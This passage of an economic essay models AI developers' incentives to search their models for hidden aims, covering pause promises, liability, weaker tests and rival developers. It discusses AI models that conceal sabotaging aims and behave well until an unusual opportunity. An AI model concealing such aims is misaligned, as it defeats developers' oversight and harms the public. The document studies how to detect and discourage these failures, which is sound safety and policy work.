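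Immature methods make the developer more reluctant to look for hazards, because a false alarm may force it to pause. Suppose an interpretability study would detect 60% of sabotaging models but also raise an alarm about 10% of harmless ones. Three-quarters of its alarms would be false. If every alarm led to a pause, the study would be worth about −40 to the developer but about 22 to society.

The developer would much prefer to promise to investigate each alarm. If a further check costing 20 could reliably tell true alarms from false ones, the study would be worth about 24 to the developer and 48 to society. We should therefore expect developers to treat interpretability results as reasons for more tests, not as triggers. But a developer that cared only about the public would do the same, so we couldn't infer much about a developer's motives from this behaviour alone.

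Outside evaluators can give the developer a reason to search if they are likely enough to find what it misses. If their discovering the aim after release would cost the developer 1,500, it gains from a free search when the chance of that discovery is above 27%. Evaluators who can only talk to the model may fall well short of that chance, while those who can examine its internals might not.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, anyone can examine the model. Such developers should therefore worry more about outsiders finding hazards. But they can't take the weights back, so finding a hazard after release prevents less harm.

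### Where developers would look less

If developers were avoiding costly findings, they would study models covered by a promise to pause less than other models. Suppose a developer would learn something worth 10, after research costs, from studying a retired model for hidden aims. On a new model covered by the promise, a finding would force a pause, so the same study is worth −5.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which may offer a test of whether the pledge had discouraged searching for hazards. If it had, Anthropic should have begun to examine new models more closely before release. A fair comparison would include developers whose policies did not change, because interpretability methods were improving for everyone. The effect might be small, since the old pledge depended mainly on models' capabilities.

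A promise to pause should also shift research towards questions that help sell the product. Suppose the developer can run only one of two studies. The first would make the model more accurate and is worth 20 to the developer, but it cannot reveal a hidden aim. The second is worth 30 and would certainly reveal any hidden aim. The developer would normally choose the second study, but the promise reduces its value to 15, so the developer chooses the first.

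A developer may even prefer a worse test. Suppose it has promised to pause only when the evidence makes it more likely than not that a model has a hidden aim. A decisive test would force it to pause whenever the aim was real. A less accurate test catches 90% of models with the aim but also flags 11% of those without it, so a flagged model has only a 30% chance of having the aim. The developer then doesn't have to pause, but it can add monitoring that costs 40 and halves the harm.

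The decisive test prevents more harm on average than the vague test (500 compared with 225), but it is worth −15 to the developer, while the vague test is worth about 3. So a developer might run many tests and take the results seriously, but still avoid the one test that would settle the question.

The timing of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. Suppose the developer can fix a hazard after release by replacing the model with a corrected version, which costs 50 and doesn't interrupt sales. A quarter of the harm will have happened by then. Looking for the hazard after release is worth 0.05 × (300 − 50) = 12.5 to the developer, so it waits. If finding the hazard late cost more than finding it early, as it did for the heater company, the developer would look before release.

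Developers would also write less down, because their records can become evidence against them. According to *Operational Agency*, the law expects more care from people with superior skill or knowledge. If so, a developer with an excellent interpretability team might face a higher standard than one without, which would give it a reason to keep the team small. Secrecy may also reduce the share of the harm that developers bear. According to Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, a lack of transparency about testing makes it harder to establish who should be liable.

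The law could instead give developers a reason to keep records. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists the adequacy of testing before release as a factor in whether an AI model is defective. Under such a law, a developer with no record of its tests would have trouble showing that they were adequate.

### When the developer writes its own trigger

An AI developer that writes its own promise chooses *K* as well as how hard to search.

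Suppose that a search with probability *q* of detecting a hidden aim costs 10*q*², and that the developer considers a weaker promise, to release the model to fewer customers and monitor them closely if it finds a hidden aim. Keeping this promise costs 100 instead of 700, but prevents only 60% of the harm.

Detection is now worth 0.05 × (0.6 × 400 − 100) = 7 to the developer, instead of −15, so it chooses a 35% chance of detection. The softer response prevents 60% of the harm when the developer detects the hazard, or 21% of the total. With the promise to pause, the developer wouldn't have looked and would have prevented none of the harm.

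In general, a softer promise increases search if the developer saves more on the response than it loses from its share of the extra harm. Total harm falls only if *qs* rises, where *q* is the chance of detection and *s* is the fraction of the harm that the response prevents. So *q* must grow by a larger factor than *s* shrinks.

| Developer's own loss if it misses the aim | Harm prevented with a promise to pause | Harm prevented with the softer promise |
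|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 21% |
| 800 | 25% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 60% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% |

The softer promise reduces harm if the developer would lose between about 170 and 940 from missing its aim. Below 170, the developer does not search for hazards, whichever promise it has made. Between 940 and 1,500, the softer promise increases harm, because the developer would have searched hard anyway and now responds less fully. Above 1,500, the developer pauses under either promise, because it loses the least by pausing.

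A promise can also be too weak to prevent much harm. If the developer with a loss of 400 promises only to publish an analysis, which costs 10 and prevents 5% of the harm, it chooses a 2.5% chance of detecting the hazard and prevents about a thousandth of the harm on average.

The case for softening the promise to pause is weaker if developers can learn about hidden aims without searching for them. Suppose the same developer has a 30% chance of noticing the aim because the model misbehaves during ordinary work. Under the promise to pause, the developer doesn't search, but pausing when it notices the aim prevents 30% of the harm. Under the softer promise, it also searches and detects the aim 47% of the time, but its weaker response prevents only about 28% of the harm.

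A developer might still make a strict promise, because customers, employees and governments approve of it. If they can see the promise but not the search, the cheapest way to win their approval is to promise a lot and search little. Suppose the promise to pause earns goodwill worth 20. If the developer has a 30% chance of noticing the aim by accident, the promise costs it only 0.05 × 0.3 × 300 = 4.5 on average. A strict promise is therefore weak evidence of caution unless outsiders can also see how hard the developer searches.

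The developer may also rewrite its promise after finding the aim. If this costs it 150 in lost trust, rewriting the promise and releasing the model would cost 550 in total, including its share of the harm. Pausing would cost 700, so the developer rewrites the promise. Detection is then worth −7.5 to the developer, so it still avoids looking, but a finding would no longer prevent any harm.

A small knowledge penalty had the same effect on the heater company. A rule that revisions apply only to later models would make the developer act on what it found, but would lower the value of looking to −15 again.

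A developer can avoid the 150 by loosening its promise before anyone finds a hazard. Developers doing this would tend to loosen a promise just before a study that might trigger it, or soon after an early hint of trouble. Anthropic's frequent revisions don't by themselves show this, since a company still learning to write a workable policy would also revise it often.

### Economic models of AI testing

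Economists who model AI regulation usually assume that the regulator writes the rules. The models closest to the question of how hard firms look for hazards appear in two versions of a paper in which the developer decides whether to test its product on a limited group of users. In the earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chooses how novel to make its AI. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on other people are less certain. Testing on even a tiny group reveals these effects perfectly, so the developer chooses only whether to test, not how thoroughly.

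Suppose a licence for the AI sells for $10, and the AI is equally likely to do no harm to other people or $30 of harm per licence. The average harm of $15 exceeds the price, so society would rather test the AI than release it to everyone at once. The developer releases it if it has no liability, but tests it if it must pay for all the harm.

Now suppose the developer never has to pay more than its revenue. It expects to pay $10 half the time, or $5 on average, so it releases the AI without a test. But if a compulsory test shows that the AI is harmful, the developer withdraws it, because releasing it would mean handing over all the revenue and suffering a little from the harm as well. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended combining compulsory testing with liability, even if the liability is limited. Requiring approval without liability was not enough, because developers would still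 make their systems too novel.

The latest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), drops the choice of novelty but lets the developer be more optimistic than the regulator. If the developer thinks there is only a one in six chance of the $30 of harm, it expects to pay $5 per licence even if it is fully liable, so it again releases the AI without a test. The paper now recommends that the regulator limit the number of first users and approve a wider release only if the results justify it. The two recommendations differ mainly because the papers assume different problems.

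In the 2026 version, the developer chooses how hard to search by choosing how many users to include in a test, since a test with more users is more likely to produce information. When an unregulated developer does test, it tests on too many people because it ignores most of the harm the test does to them. This result doesn't apply to interpretability studies, which don't expose users to the model. Test results are public in both versions, so the developer can't hide them.

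The approval rule gives the developer a new reason to want information, one that is absent from the heater model. If early uncertainty is high and the test reveals nothing, the regulator refuses a wider release. Suppose our developer would earn 1,000 from its model but could release it only after an accurate interpretability study had cleared it. The study would then be worth 950 to the developer instead of −15. The developer would want to run the study, but it would also want a test that was easy to pass.

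Optimism can produce the same lack of testing as strategic ignorance. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed startups. An optimistic developer sees little point in paying for tests, but it should accept a free one because it expects to pass. It may also sincerely make strict promises because it expects never to have to act on them.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers harms that appear only when people use AI. In the model, a planner decides how widely society should adopt AI, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to be discovered. The model doesn't include a separate choice about how hard to search for harms.

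Suppose a year of AI use brings 10 of benefit but does 30 of damage if the AI is harmful, and that next year's gains count for 90% as much as this year's. If the chance of harm is 40%, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first year. But it also reveals whether the AI is harmful, which gives society a 60% chance of gaining 10 the next year. That chance is worth 5.4 now, which is more than the expected loss of 2, so adoption is worthwhile.

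If society can reverse its decision, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 49% chance of harm. If it can't, immediate full adoption is best only up to about a 21% chance. (In a draft, Gans (2024), the formula for the reversible case has a minus sign where the derivation gives a plus. The minus sign would put the limit at about 90% instead of 49%.)

By contrast, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), society learns about the risks over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because it doesn't depend on anyone using AI. In this model, too, no one chooses how hard to search for hazards.

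An AI with hidden aims may give no warning, however many people use it, if it behaves well until it gets an unusual opportunity. Yet in Gans's model, every year without visible damage makes the AI seem safer. Studying the AI's internals might provide a warning, but neither model explains how much effort a developer would put into this.

Safety rules can also change how companies divide the work of making a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The companies choose how much safety to add, but the model doesn't cover how hard they look for hazards.

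Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, for a total of 2, and makes a profit of 1.5. Suppose the law then requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 1.8 units. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 1.8. The developer's profit rises to 1.8 and the specialist's falls to 0.18. The product is also less safe than without the rule, with 1.8 units instead of 2.

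Setting minimum standards for both companies avoids this. If the developer must reach 1.2 units and the specialist 2.4, each adds 1.2 and makes 1.68, so both are better off and the product is safer. (In the paper, the companies also bargain over how to share the revenue, which this example holds fixed.)

A duty to test might backfire in the same way if it applied only to businesses that adapt AI models. The original developer could test less and rely on those businesses, which might not be able to examine the model's internals.

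Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, study how liability affects research that makes AI less dangerous. They find that making developers pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society, even if it discourages some research. But liability alone can't produce the best outcome when the research targets extreme risks, and regulation may do better. In their model, liability affects how much effort developers put into research that aims to reduce a risk, whereas a search for hazards might only reveal one.

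### When rivals may share the hazard

If two developers train their models in similar ways, finding a hidden aim in one model is a reason to suspect that the other has one too. Each developer would prefer that its rival make the discovery. The rival would pay for the search and, if only its own promise to pause applied, would lose customers by pausing. The other developer would gain those customers and learn about its own model without paying for a search.

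A finding that obliged both developers to pause would change this. Neither would lose customers to the other, so *K* would fall from 700 to 300 and detection would be worth 5 to each. But if either could rely on the other's discovery, both might wait. Suppose the study costs 4 and neither developer knows what the other will do. In the model's symmetric equilibrium, each runs the study with a probability of one in five, leaving a 64% chance that neither does. Sharing the cost would solve the problem, since each would pay 2 for something worth 5.

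Askell and colleagues argue that such cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and all lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a developer loses little by cooperating when others don't and gains little by not cooperating when others do. Interpretability research might meet some of these conditions, because developers can share a method without sharing the models they use it on.

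Trout argues that developers do too little safety research because much of the benefit goes to others. He also warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore has some reason to worry about hazards in its rivals' models. But it would bear only part of the damage to the industry if it neglected hazards in its own.

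A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would strengthen that concern by making leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for. This would give them a financial reason to monitor each other, which in the heater model would raise the chance of outside discovery. Monitoring would be better at finding hidden aims if developers let their rivals' researchers examine their models, but they might refuse for commercial reasons.

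### Reasons to expect more searching

The strongest argument against the pessimistic predictions is that the expected cost of looking may be quite small. In the example, a pause costs the developer 700 but saves it 400, and there is only a 5% chance that it will need one. The promise therefore makes the study worth only 15 less (5% of 300). If understanding the model's internals also helps the developer fix bugs or make the model more reliable, those benefits could easily be worth more than 15.

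The developer's incentives change once it has a reason for suspicion. If a first test raises the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to 40%, a decisive second test is worth −120 to the developer, and small product improvements no longer make up for that. So a developer that practices strategic ignorance might still have a large interpretability team that publishes often. The ignorance would be more likely to show up in what the developer does after that team sees something worrying.

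The people who work for AI developers also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, assume that companies seek only profit just to analyse a worst case. They say that other motives generally favour more responsible development. Researchers may want to publish what they find, and those who can easily get another job can leave a company that won't let them look for hazards.

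Employees who might speak out can either discourage or encourage a developer to look for hazards. The chance that they leak a bad finding can make looking less attractive, as it did for the heater company. But an AI researcher can also tell people that managers refused to allow a study. Refusing always gives the researcher something to disclose, while a study has only a one in twenty chance of producing a bad finding. If the developer would lose more than 15 from the resignations, failed recruitment and bad publicity that follow a refusal, it will allow the study.

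Developers have also looked for problems and acted on them, most clearly when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Guerreiro and colleagues cite another example, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks. They say many people had thought it implausible that a company would limit a release for this purpose.

These examples show that developers sometimes accept a large *K*, but they don't show that developers look everywhere they should. A developer that avoided costly searches would still discover some problems by accident and might deal with them properly. The public also sees only what developers disclose or someone leaks, so the examples can't include a hidden aim that no one has looked for.

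### Telling avoidance from other explanations

An AI developer might do little to search for hazards because of strategic ignorance, optimism, a shortage of researchers or poor methods. More detailed records could help distinguish these causes.

| What to compare | If developers avoid costly findings | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of models with and without a binding promise | Fewer where a finding would bind, even at the same cost | Similar effort after allowing for cost and risk |
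| Work after a worrying first result | Researchers move to other projects or repeat vague tests | Researchers run the most decisive affordable test |
| Research topics | Studies likely to reveal hidden aims lose funding even when equally useful for products | Funding follows usefulness and risk |
| Dates of studies and releases | Many studies begin just after release, though researchers could have begun earlier | Studies begin when the model and methods are ready |
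| Written reports | Bad results produce fewer or vaguer reports than good ones | Researchers record both in similar detail |
| Changes to promises | Requirements loosen just before risky studies or after hints of trouble | Changes follow new evidence in either direction |
| Reasons for pausing | Mostly accidents and outside discoveries | Often the developer's own planned searches |
| Staff departures | Researchers report that managers blocked studies | Researchers who leave and can speak freely report no such refusals |

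Each pattern has innocent explanations. Developers might study older models because they are smaller and cheaper to examine, or study models after release because some problems appear only in use. An auditor could rule out some of these explanations by comparing the studies researchers proposed with those managers approved. Counting only published papers would miss the rejected proposals, which matter most for this comparison.

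The best test might be to offer a developer a free examination of its new model's internals while its existing promise remains in force. A developer that lacked money or researchers should accept, and so should one that was confident of passing. A developer that feared the result would refuse or ask to change the promise first. A developer might also refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, so the examiners should offer to work on the developer's computers and report only whether they found something the promise covered.
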